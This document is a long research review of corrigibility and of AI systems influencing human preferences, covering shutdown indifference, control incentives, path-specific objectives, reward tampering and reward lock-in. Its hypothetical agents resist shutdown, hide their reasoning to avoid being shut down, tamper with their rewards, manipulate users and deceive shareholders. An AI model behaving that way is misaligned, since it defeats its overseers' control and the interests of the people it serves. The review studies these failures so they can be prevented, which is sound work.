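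*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five utility functions instead of balancing them. The ordinary task comes last, and the agent uses a lower function only to choose between options that tie on everything above it. One of the higher functions requires the agent to leave the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. The building-site agent would then never give up safe machinery for 0.01 points. But ranking has a drawback that Soares and colleagues had pointed out ten years earlier. An agent that must preserve shutdown "at all costs" might use its resources to repeatedly check that its principal can still shut it down.

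*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from the observation that an agent has no reason to spend effort preventing a correction if it can refuse the correction without losing reward. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and one square on the way may trigger a request to shut down. A button off to the side disables such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10 by the direct route and 9 with a detour to the button, and the request comes half the time. An agent that has to obey requests expects only 5 from the direct route, so it makes the detour. Hudson's method lets the agent refuse without penalty and rewards each route by what the agent predicts it would earn if it refused. It also gives the agent a small bonus for accepting. The direct route now earns 10 and the detour 9, so the agent takes the direct route, and the bonus gives it a reason to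 shut down if asked.

In Hudson's experiments, a prompt-only version of this method greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down. Applying it to persuasion raises two difficulties. First, as Hudson notes, it doesn't strictly discourage an agent from preventing a correction when doing so requires no sacrifice, and an AI that talks to its principal all day sacrifices almost nothing by adding a reassuring sentence. Second, the method is designed to leave the agent's other actions unchanged, so the travel assistant would accept a shutdown but keep pitching cruises until then.

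### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

Removing the assistant's reason for pitching requires a way to find such reasons. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which consist of points joined by arrows, with no loops. One point stands for the AI's decision, another for its reward, and the others for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the travel assistant, one arrow runs from the message to the client's preference, and another from her preference to her satisfaction, which is the reward. A separate route might run from the message to the accuracy of her booking and then to her satisfaction, since a clear message helps her book the right dates.

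An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. To test this, take the agent's best policy and imagine changing only the variable, giving it the value X(a) that it would have had under some other action a. There is a control incentive if, for some a,

E[score with X set to X(a)] ≠ E[score].

The assistant's best policy is to pitch, which scores 9.6. If it made the same pitch but the client had the preference that plain facts would have given her, it would score 6. Because these scores differ, the assistant has a control incentive over her preference. The pitch may also change her opinion of the assistant's prose style. If that opinion doesn't affect her satisfaction, changing it back wouldn't change the score, so the assistant has no control incentive over it.

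A quicker test uses only the arrows. A diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when one can follow the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers, but a path doesn't guarantee one because the incentive also depends on the numbers. For example, if a client would enjoy the cruise and the walk equally, the assistant would gain nothing by switching her from one to the other, even though the arrows would be the same.

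This guarantee holds only if the diagram is accurate. *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams of the same situation, one of which omits an arrow from a variable to the reward, and only the complete diagram shows the correct incentives. An engineer who forgot that customers' moods affect their ratings would find no incentive to influence moods, and could approve a system that mostly works to influence them.

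The test also doesn't distinguish counsel from manipulation. An AI doctor rewarded for its patients' health has a control incentive over their desire for treatment, whether it shows them an accurate scan or frightens them with a false one. Several popular safety measures also leave the incentive in place. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the test to systems that learn from human feedback. A second AI could advise the human on what feedback to give, or the human could use tools that show the first AI's internal workings. Either might make manipulation harder, but a path still runs from the first AI's behaviour, through the human's preferences, to the feedback, and that AI now also has a reason to fool the adviser or the tools.

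### Delicate state

Designers could instead try to reward the AI for giving people the right preferences, but someone would have to write down which preferences those are. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

They describe several ways writing the reward can be hard. There may be no proper ranking, as with people's political views, or there may be one that nobody trusts the designers to describe. The AI may be able to tamper with whatever enforces the reward. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a trading system earned points for moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, just as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

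The rest of the world is robust, meaning that ordinary rewards work well enough for it. For example, a video company knows what bandwidth costs and can subtract that cost from its recommender's reward. But a recommender rewarded for viewing still gains from changing viewers' tastes, even if the reward leaves those tastes out.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose to remove that gain when calculating the score. The engineer chooses a default action, d, and works out what the delicate state Z would have been if the AI had taken it. Each action a that the AI considers then gets the score

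score(a) = E[return if the AI does a, with Z as it would have been under d].

The action has its usual effect on everything else. In the diagram, this amounts to cutting the arrows that lead into Z from the action and from the robust state. No path then runs from the decision through Z to the reward, so an AI that maximises this score has no control incentive over Z. (When an AI makes a series of decisions, it also has to assume something about its later ones, and it uses the policy it expects to follow.)

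In their worked example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it goes the long way round, the ice cream has mostly melted and the agent earns 1. The short way would earn it 10, but a man is standing on the path. The agent could push him into the river and then take the short way.

An ordinary agent pushes the man into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. A path-specific objective treats the man's position as delicate and holds it fixed at "on the path". Under this objective the short way earns nothing, because the man still counts as blocking it even after he is pushed. The agent therefore takes the long way, which earns 1.

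If the man has already fallen into the river by himself, the agent takes the short path, because it plans from wherever he is now. Farquhar and colleagues also test a version that acts at random one time in ten, so it sometimes knocks him in by accident and then uses the open path. This version averages 1.43 points, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each time it knocks him in. With the same penalty, the ordinary agent scores minus 1, while the agent that never acts at random scores 1 with or without it. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, but the objective gives the agent no more reason to help the man out of the river than to push him in.

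In the travel assistant example, the client's preference is the delicate state and sending plain facts is the default. Given plain facts, she wants a walking holiday. The calculation ignores the change the pitch would make to her preference, so the pitch scores 6, the value of the walking holiday, and plain facts score the same. The assistant has no reason either to make the pitch or to refrain from it. If the pitch takes any effort, the assistant will send the facts. If her sister has already talked her into a cruise, it will look for a good cruise.

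Scheduling the pitch also no longer raises the assistant's score. With her preference held at walking, the holiday is worth 10 in sunshine and 2 in rain whatever the assistant schedules, so the score stays at 6. If there were a 30% chance that she would want the cruise even after being told the plain facts, every message would score 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2, and the assistant would have a reason to be ready for either choice.

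Removing this incentive doesn't guarantee that she keeps her preference, because the assistant might still make its pitch for another reason, such as prolonging the conversation. Path-specific objectives are safe only if preferences are stable enough to withstand influence that isn't meant to change them.

### A recommender that changes its users

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which was built to study systems that change the people they serve. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user visits the service, a small neural network picks the article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much the top article interests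 them. They also become slightly more interested in the top article's type, whichever type it is. This increase in interest is a crude version of a real effect, in which people find a story more believable if they have seen it before.

The network is trained to predict clicks. Its predictions can improve because it learns what users like or because users become easier to predict. Its basic training scores it only on how well it predicted the latest clicks, so it doesn't learn that today's recommendations make tomorrow's users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, because the system would gain from making users more predictable but doesn't act on that incentive.

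They then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They trained 20 networks, and every ten steps they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. The networks learned faster and became more accurate. Users' interests also changed sooner and moved further from where they began, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service. The selection step favoured networks whose users had become predictable, even though the networks' prediction task had not changed.

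This extra effect appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate networks changed their users less with population-based training than without it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong systems can exploit the incentive, so a test on a weak system could give false reassurance.

They also built simple tests in which this kind of incentive is easy to see. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a full point on the next turn. The agent is trained to maximise only its points on the present turn, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has picked up an incentive to influence its own future. Agents almost never cooperated under basic training, but often did under population-based training with a large population. Q-learning, another common learning method, failed the test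 by cooperating in 10 of 30 runs without any population, though only from certain starting conditions.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes would benefit the next one to arrive. This worked well in the simple tests, although agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the news service.

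For their own test, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a news service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps and repeated it with 100 random seeds. Every ten steps, when the selection step compared networks, it scored each one as if users' interests were what they would have been without that network's influence. They tried three ways of estimating those interests:

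- The first held interests where they were at the start.
- The second simulated how interests would have developed if the service had recommended articles at random.
- The third assumed that each user's favourite type of article would become slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Compared with ordinary selection, all three reduced the drift in users' interests by a similar amount, and the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving learners between environments seemed to work at first, but those networks eventually became more accurate and caused more drift.

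The drift continued under all three. Even a service that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate service caused more, because it kept showing people the same topics. Ward and colleagues therefore list echo chambers among the problems that path-specific objectives don't solve.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a constraint that would apply to this kind of drift. It limits how far and how quickly the preferences people are likely to have under the AI's policy may diverge from those they would have under a baseline policy. It covers accidental as well as deliberate influence. But it also gives the AI a reason to influence preferences again, because an AI close to the limit has a reason to stop people from changing further, even when they have good reasons of their own to change.

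### Why the method needs a model of the person

Farquhar and colleagues could rerun the simulation with different recommendations and see what users would have wanted. A real news service can't do that, and it usually can't find out through experiments, however many users it has.

The travel assistant shows why. Suppose the pitch keeps the client browsing for an hour, while plain facts would have kept her for five minutes. The assistant legitimately earns points for time spent browsing, but browsing also shapes what she wants later. To calculate the path-specific score of the pitch, we have to combine the hour of browsing it caused with the later preferences she would have had after five minutes. Sending the pitch to half of a large group and the facts to the other half would show the total effect of each message, but not the value of this combination, because no client can browse for both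 an hour and only five minutes.

Farquhar and colleagues draw on a general theorem about when experiments can measure an effect along only some of its causal paths. This is difficult when something the action affects, such as browsing time, influences the result both through a path that counts and through one that doesn't. The difficulty disappears if there is only one step. Over several steps, engineers need a model of how the person's preferences change, and that model relies on assumptions that data alone cannot confirm.

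Even if the model of a person's preferences is inaccurate, an AI scored against it gains nothing under that score by changing the real preferences, as long as the estimates do not depend in any way on what the AI does. The inaccuracy can still lead a recommender to serve tastes its users don't have. The model has to represent what a person wants, which engineers can only partly observe. They also have to decide where a preference begins and ends, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the unsolved difficulties. Ward and colleagues point to work by Carroll and others that infers a model of changing preferences from recorded interactions between users and a recommender, though only in a toy setting.

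### What the AI has no reason to tell people

Even if all of this works and an AI has no incentive to influence whether its principal shuts it down, the principal might still fail to shut it down when they should. Carey and Everitt ask what else an AI must do for people to be in control of it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which may shape the conversation to keep a user from leaving, or open a new window when they leave.

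Carey and Everitt set three conditions. The AI is obedient if it shuts down itself and any agents it has created whenever someone tells it to. It ensures vigilance if the human asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better than letting the AI continue. It is cautious if shutting it down never leaves people worse off than some neutral level. Caution is needed because an AI could otherwise make itself indispensable, and then even a vigilant human wouldn't shut it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions brings the human at least that neutral level of benefit on average.

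With the right compensation, a utility-indifferent AI obeys the instructions it receives if it still can, but it may already have built other agents that cannot be stopped. A causally indifferent AI avoids that mistake. To prove that the human stays vigilant under either design, Carey and Everitt must assume that an AI with no interest in the instruction will leave the human vigilant, and this assumption can fail.

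In one example, a human prefers shutdown half the time and, if left alone, asks for it exactly when they prefer it. Manipulation can stop them from asking, and it also raises the AI's ordinary reward even if the human's instruction stays the same. Both kinds of indifferent AI therefore manipulate the human and then obey whatever instruction the human gives. The human loses a quarter of a point on average and would have done better if the AI had shut down. Each AI makes shutdown less likely as a side effect of pursuing its ordinary reward, without trying to avoid shutdown.

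An indifferent AI also has no reason to share information that would change the human's choice. Suppose the travel assistant learns that a landslide has closed most of the paths, so the walking holiday is now worth only 1 to the client. If she knew, she would switch to the cruise, which is worth 2. If the objective treats her choice of holiday as delicate and holds it at walking, the assistant earns 1 whether or not it tells her, so it keeps quiet if telling her takes any effort. Holding her choice at the cruise instead would not help, because the assistant would then earn 2 either way. The objective gives no credit for anything that works by changing what she chooses, as most useful advice does.

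The engineers could instead treat only her tastes as delicate and let her plans vary. The AI would then earn 2 for telling her about the landslide, and nothing extra for using a pitch to give her a new taste for cruises. This looks right for a holiday, but it would leave the newspaper's agent free to lie to the editors about bankruptcy, since that lie changes only their plans. Narrowing the delicate state gives an AI more ways to keep itself running, but if the state is broad enough to block them all, the AI gains nothing by telling people what they need to know.

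Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that treats obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed requirements and lets the AI pursue its task only within them. The algorithm would work, but vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human, and engineers who could specify that would have little need to correct the AI. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the algorithm by combining methods. For example, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, while indifference removes the incentive to lie. Even an AI that met all three requirements could influence people in other ways, as long as it did enough good to make up for it. For instance, it might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power.

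*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether an AI should be neutral about shutdown. Soares and colleagues required that an agent neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one, and utility indifference is meant to satisfy both requirements. The 2026 paper keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them. An agent whose actions are about to lead to a catastrophe ought to be able to encourage people to shut it down, but an agent that is perfectly indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to warn them.

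## Serving present preferences, or those the person would have had anyway

An AI that doesn't serve the preferences people end up with still has to serve some preferences, or it would have no reason to book one holiday rather than another. It could serve the preferences its principal has now, before it has had a chance to change them, or those the principal would have had later without its influence. In both cases, the AI gains nothing by giving people new preferences that are easier to satisfy, because its score doesn't depend on satisfying them. But it can have other reasons to influence what people want, and it can still serve people badly.

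### Judging the future by today's goal

The first idea comes from work on agents that tamper with their own rewards. A reward function is the program that turns the state of the world into an agent's score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares let the agent change the reward function. An ordinary agent, which maximises the total reward it will ever receive, uses those squares to make both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then pushes them all into the goal area.

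Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent evaluates the future with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, m is the last step, and Θₖ is the reward function in place at step k. An ordinary agent would use Θₜ in each term, meaning whatever reward function is in place by then. Everitt and colleagues call the remedy current-reward-function optimisation. Making diamonds pay as well no longer helps the agent, because its present reward function judges the result and still pays only for rocks.

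This doesn't settle what the agent should expect itself to do after someone changes its goal. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, once the user has corrected it, push them out again to make room for diamonds. The agent could plan for such a correction in two ways.

A change-considering agent predicts that it would collect diamonds after the correction, which would be a waste by the standard of its present goal. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The newspaper's agent had the same reason to stop the editors from rewriting its goal.

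A change-ignoring agent plans as if it will pursue its present goal at every later step, even if its reward function changes, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. It sets off for the rocks, crosses the user's square on the way, receives the correction and collects diamonds instead.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it. For corrigibility, letting the user change it matters more. Engineers may make this choice unintentionally when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning tends to produce change-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, a closely related method, tend to produce change-considering ones.

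### The company and its shareholders

In the grid world, the user always wants diamonds, and only the agent's goal changes. But real principals change their minds. For example, an AI might run a company for shareholders who at first want only profit. If they saw strong evidence that the company was contributing to global warming, they would accept lower profits in return for lower emissions, and the AI's goal would change to match.

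If the AI is change-considering, it has a reason to stop the shareholders from learning about global warming. It expects that once they want lower emissions, it will cut emissions at the expense of the profit it is pursuing now. It could give them false figures, or try to convince them that global warming isn't real. Keeping their opinions unchanged would protect its current goal without altering its reward function, and the shareholders would probably think it was doing exactly what they asked.

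A change-ignoring AI has no reason to lie, since it plans as if it will go on pursuing profit whatever the shareholders think. Because this assumption is false, the AI can behave erratically. It might sign a twenty-year coal contract that makes sense only if it maximises profit for the whole term, then pay to break it the following spring. It also has no reason to volunteer the emissions figures if preparing them takes any effort, however much the shareholders would want to see them.

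### An honest film about cruises

In the holiday example, the client at first values the walking holiday at 6 and the cruise at 2. Suppose the travel assistant judges by those values but books whatever she asks for when the time comes. The pitch, which has a probability of 0.9 of making her want the cruise, now scores

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4.

Plain facts score 6, so the assistant doesn't make the pitch. So far, this is what its designers wanted.

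But the calculation does not depend on what the pitch contains. Suppose the assistant could send her an honest film about life on board that is just as likely to make her want a cruise, and that she would be glad to have seen. The film also scores 2.4, so the assistant withholds it. The assistant would also have a reason to talk her out of answering when her sister rings.

This assistant is change-considering, because it knows it will book what she later asks for. A change-ignoring assistant plans as if it will book the walking holiday regardless, so the facts, the pitch and the film all score 6. If she then asks for a cruise, a change-ignoring assistant whose goal updates will book one, while one whose goal is fixed will book a walking holiday she no longer wants.

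The same thing can happen with correction. Suppose the principal currently wants the AI to keep running. A later shutdown is a loss by that standard, so a change-considering AI has a reason to keep the principal from ever wanting one. It may withhold an honest account of its faults, though it won't try to make the principal fonder of it than they are today.

One could reply that the client wants to be well informed before she decides, as well as wanting a walking holiday, and that an AI serving her present preferences should count both. If she values seeing the film for its own sake at w, the film scores 2.4 + w, and the assistant shows it if w is greater than 3.6. This helps in principle, but the outcome depends entirely on w, and it is hard to say how much you would value having your tastes changed by a film you haven't seen. Carroll and colleagues, who built the model about Bob and the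 conspiracy theories, list the lack of explicit preferences of this kind as a limitation of their model.

Serving present preferences can also lead an AI to manipulate someone who wants their own preferences to change. Max Harms, a corrigibility researcher, imagines that on Monday he wants to be keener on exercise by Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that served whatever he wanted on Monday might decide that his mistrust was unjustified and do it anyway. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions instead, even if the mistrust is unjustified.

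### Locking in what someone wants today

Carroll and colleagues call the general problem "reward lock-in". Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he wants. An AI that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifts back to his old views, it will convert him again, even though he now objects. Asking him every few months whether his preferences have changed may not help, because the AI will have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he will give the same answer.

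They also apply this to a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a human make onion soup together. The human enjoys delivering finished soups and doesn't enjoy handling onions. But people in this version come to like whatever they do, and handling a single onion would move the human's tastes halfway towards onions. Suppose the human walks past the onions and decides to drop one in a pot, which would help the team's score. A robot that serves the human's initial tastes would still have a reason to block the human, because someone who likes onions will deliver fewer soups later.

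In both cases the AI protects the preferences it serves, but it can also have a reason to change them. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee for change-ignoring agents assumes, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. They mention an exception in which an agent changes its goal to convince others that it will cooperate. A person's preferences are never private in this sense, because the person also acts on them.

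In another case from Carroll and colleagues, a man called Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI that serves his present wish can satisfy it perfectly by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he wants three units and drinks two. His situation improves from minus 1 to 0 by his original standard, but it scores minus 5 by his new one, which counts both the missed target and the anxiety. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but it shows how an AI could change what someone wants to get them to do what they used to want.

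Another of their cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at minus 10. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. His change of heart is a side effect of the AI's plan, whereas the plan in Charlie's case depended on Charlie coming to want more water. The AI ignores Derek's change of heart because it doesn't count his new preferences.

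### What the person would have wanted anyway

People's preferences change even when no AI is involved, so it may be better to ask what they would have come to want without the AI. This requires a baseline, such as the AI doing nothing. Designers can then judge results by the preferences people would have had under that baseline, or penalise the AI for shifting people's preferences away from them.

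Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. In the grid world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Path-specific objectives work similarly when they hold a person's preferences fixed at what they would have been under the default action.

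Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, such an agent would influence its actual reward function only to learn more about the one it would have had. This is usually welcome, though it might lead an AI to interrogate people. More seriously, the agent may ignore a real correction that wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy for the company's AI is to do nothing, and the shareholders learn about the emissions from a report the AI wrote. Without the report they would still want only profit, so the AI keeps pursuing profit after they tell it to stop.

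A baseline can also hide harm. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a news service can recommend ordinary news or clickbait. Readers who trust the service rate clickbait more highly, but clickbait soon disillusions them, and they then value everything the service recommends less. The baseline is ordinary news, under which readers would never have become disillusioned. A service judged by what readers would have wanted under that baseline therefore recommends clickbait at every step, because its actual readers' disillusionment doesn't count against it.

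### Penalising any difference

In 2024 Harms proposed a penalty as a stopgap. His formula takes the increase in power that an AI gives its principal and multiplies it by a measure of how similar the principal's likely values are to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The measure is 1 when the values are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge. Harms didn't know how to define the difference between good and bad ways of changing someone, so the formula discourages both. He acknowledged that it would discourage an AI from talking to people about the history of philosophy.

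Suppose the client would certainly want to walk if left alone, but has only a 10% chance of wanting to after the pitch. If we measure similarity by how much probability the two cases share, the similarity is 0.1, and the assistant loses nine-tenths of its score. It loses the same amount for the honest film.

This penalty gives the AI a reason to steer people towards whatever they would have wanted without it, so the AI is not indifferent to what they end up wanting. If a fraudster is about to talk the client into something, the assistant is penalised for warning her, because without the assistant she would have been deceived. And if the assistant has already changed her mind by accident, it has a reason to change it back. Harms accepts that such an AI might brainwash its principal into forgetting what they had learned from it.

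If the AI did nothing for a long period, its principal would presumably switch it off and build another. If the second AI would have changed the principal's values, the baseline includes those changes, and the first AI has a reason to make them too. Harms suggests comparing the AI with one that freezes for only a moment, so that the baseline is roughly what the principal wants now. The AI could then help to protect its principal from manipulation by others. However, if the baseline moves with the principal, a slow enough change incurs very little penalty at any one moment.

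Byrnes thinks Harms understated how bad the stopgap is. Even plain, true information can change what a person wants, so an AI under this penalty would have to withhold most of what it knew. Harms replied in the comments that he meant the penalty to apply only to changes in terminal values, so it would cover the stories about pigs but not the news that a shop was shut.

He allowed one exception. The AI could tell him a story about pigs if some other pressure was moving his values and the story would bring them closer to where they would have been anyway. This follows from the formula, which rewards the AI for moving his values towards the baseline from either side.

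Byrnes answered that he had considered only two options. Either the AI never changes what someone is trying to do at the moment, or it never changes what they would want after unlimited ideal reflection. Terminal values seemed to him to be a middle ground, and he asked for examples. After Harms described his drive home, Byrnes added a note to his post saying that his original objection might be overstated. He still didn't know how to build such a goal into an AI. Harms had never claimed that the stopgap was good.

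Harms's reply works only if the AI can tell a change of values from a change of plan. Carroll and colleagues doubt that it can. Current methods for learning what people want also pick up their beliefs, moods and mistakes. For example, such a method may infer from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. An AI that relied on it would mistake the effect of a good chess lesson for a change in his values. There is also little evidence about how this works in practice. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in October 2025, said that essentially no empirical work had followed from Harms's wider proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

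The baseline could also be the ideal reflection that Byrnes mentioned, meaning what the person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI would be manipulating someone if it pushed them away from those conclusions, and counselling them if it pushed them towards them. The honest film would be fine if the client would eventually have come round to cruises anyway. But Byrnes doesn't know how to build this AI either, and he lists several worries about it. A person given infinite time might go mad, and it is unclear how many people would converge on true beliefs. The AI might also resist correction now, reasoning that the idealised version of its principal would disagree.

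### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues give the most systematic comparison of these options. Their model describes each step by a world state s and the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects their judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event may be worth 100 to a person in one cognitive state and minus 100 in another. The AI influences someone if it changes the likely course of θ from what it would have been had the AI done nothing.

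The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have. Someone then has to decide whose judgement counts. The paper compares eight ways of deciding, and works out what an AI would do under each in a few small examples.

In one of these examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at minus 100. But a nudge gives her energy, and then she rates further nudges at plus 100 and also approves of being nudged when she is tired. These are the same numbers as for Bob. The table shows the best policy under each notion if Bob starts out unconverted, Diana starts out tired and Derek has not yet tried poetry.

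| Whose judgement counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each step | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Leaves him alone |
| The person at the end | Converts Bob, nudges Diana | Pushes him into poetry, stopping only at the last step |
| The person at the start | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
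| The person at each step, but the AI may not alter the course of their preferences | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person at the present step, ignoring all later ones | Leaves both alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every set of preferences, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves both alone | Leaves him alone |

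Bob and Diana share a column because the model gives them the same numbers. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone as well, since she has asked it to. No formula that depends only on these numbers can treat the two cases differently. The model could include more information, such as how each change came about, but somebody would have to decide which information matters and get it from the people concerned.

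Derek's case counts against both options in this section. The AI makes him a poet whether it serves the preferences he has at the start or those he would have had without it, because without it he would have kept his ambition and never learned that he hated a poet's life.

Only two notions leave all three people alone whatever the designers choose. One forbids the AI to alter the course of anyone's preferences, which in most of the examples rules out everything except doing nothing. The other, which Carroll and colleagues devised to allow good influence, lets the AI change a person as long as every version of that person who might result would rate its policy at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the AI must pick one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. But a policy is ruled out if even one version would rate it below inaction, and for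 Bob and Diana that again leaves only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny, and each was built to make some notion fail, so we can't infer from them how often the failures would happen in a real product. But the examples do establish that none of the eight is both safe and useful in every setting, even when the AI knows exactly what people want and how they will change. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of how to do so.

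One objection is that the AI is right to convert Bob because, if the numbers are correct, he loses 100 once and gains 100 at every step after that. This assumes that we can add up the ratings of the unconverted and converted Bob, who disagree about everything. The unconverted Bob could protect himself by rating exposure at minus a million, and the converted Bob could respond by rating it at plus ten million. Carroll and colleagues see no way to establish which ratings are right, and any attempt to combine the judgements of someone's possible future selves has the same problem.

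### Preferences that form as people are asked

Serving present preferences assumes the person already has some. *Constructive Alignment* argues that people often construct their preferences through interaction. It cites research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or name a price. After choosing, people also tend to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak.

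Suppose the client has only a vague idea that she would like a break. If the assistant asks whether she would prefer mountains or the sea, and she says mountains because she has to say something, she may then come to prefer mountains. An assistant that serves her present preferences would protect a preference that its own question had created. Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either, since she would have settled on something else if she had first talked to a friend or read a brochure.

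The paper also describes preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. These can conflict. The client may want, at the same moment, to stay in bed, to get the booking finished before lunch, and to be someone who climbs mountains. Before an AI can serve what she wants now, someone has to decide which layer it should serve. This division is finer than the one Harms makes between terminal values and plans, and it isn't obvious which of those two a commitment to being a mountaineer would be.

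Preferences can also change without any cause that an AI could be told to avoid. Many people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller, earlier one when it is close, even though they have learned nothing new and nobody has persuaded them. An AI that holds someone to their earlier preference helps them keep a resolution if they still endorse it, but overrules them if they have reconsidered and rejected it.

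*Constructive Alignment* concludes that designers should govern how people's preferences develop, so that the changes are well informed and people endorse them on reflection. It points out that societies already shape some preferences on purpose, such as when schools teach fairness and health campaigns discourage smoking. This proposal is close to the opposite of designing an AI not to optimise for what people end up wanting. Somebody has to decide which changes are good, and an AI that steers people towards those changes is optimising for their final preferences, even if the changes are good.

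## Letting future preferences count without letting the AI choose them

People want to learn and change their minds, and a client who watches an honest film about cruises may judge holidays better afterwards. An assistant that serves her present preferences has a reason to withhold the film, while one that serves whatever she ends up wanting has a reason to change what she wants with a sales pitch. Some researchers have looked for a design that avoids both problems by evaluating the AI according to a person's later preferences without letting the AI choose them.

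### Choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal from people while acting on what they have learnt so far. People's answers are evidence about the goal, but the agent can also gain by changing those answers.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it will score 10, while one who adopts medicine will score 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. They call a learning process like this riggable.

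Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever goal the child adopts. Asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would score higher under either goal, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's goal and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. The child accepts a guaranteed loss of 1 point to get the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning process is unriggable never accepts a guaranteed loss like this, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its possible goals.

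To define these terms, let h be the full history of what the agent does and observes. A learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), and e(h) is the average of those reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The process is unriggable if

E[e(h) | policy π] is the same for every policy π,

starting from any point in the history. The agent may learn a great deal, but nothing it does can move the goal in a direction it could predict.

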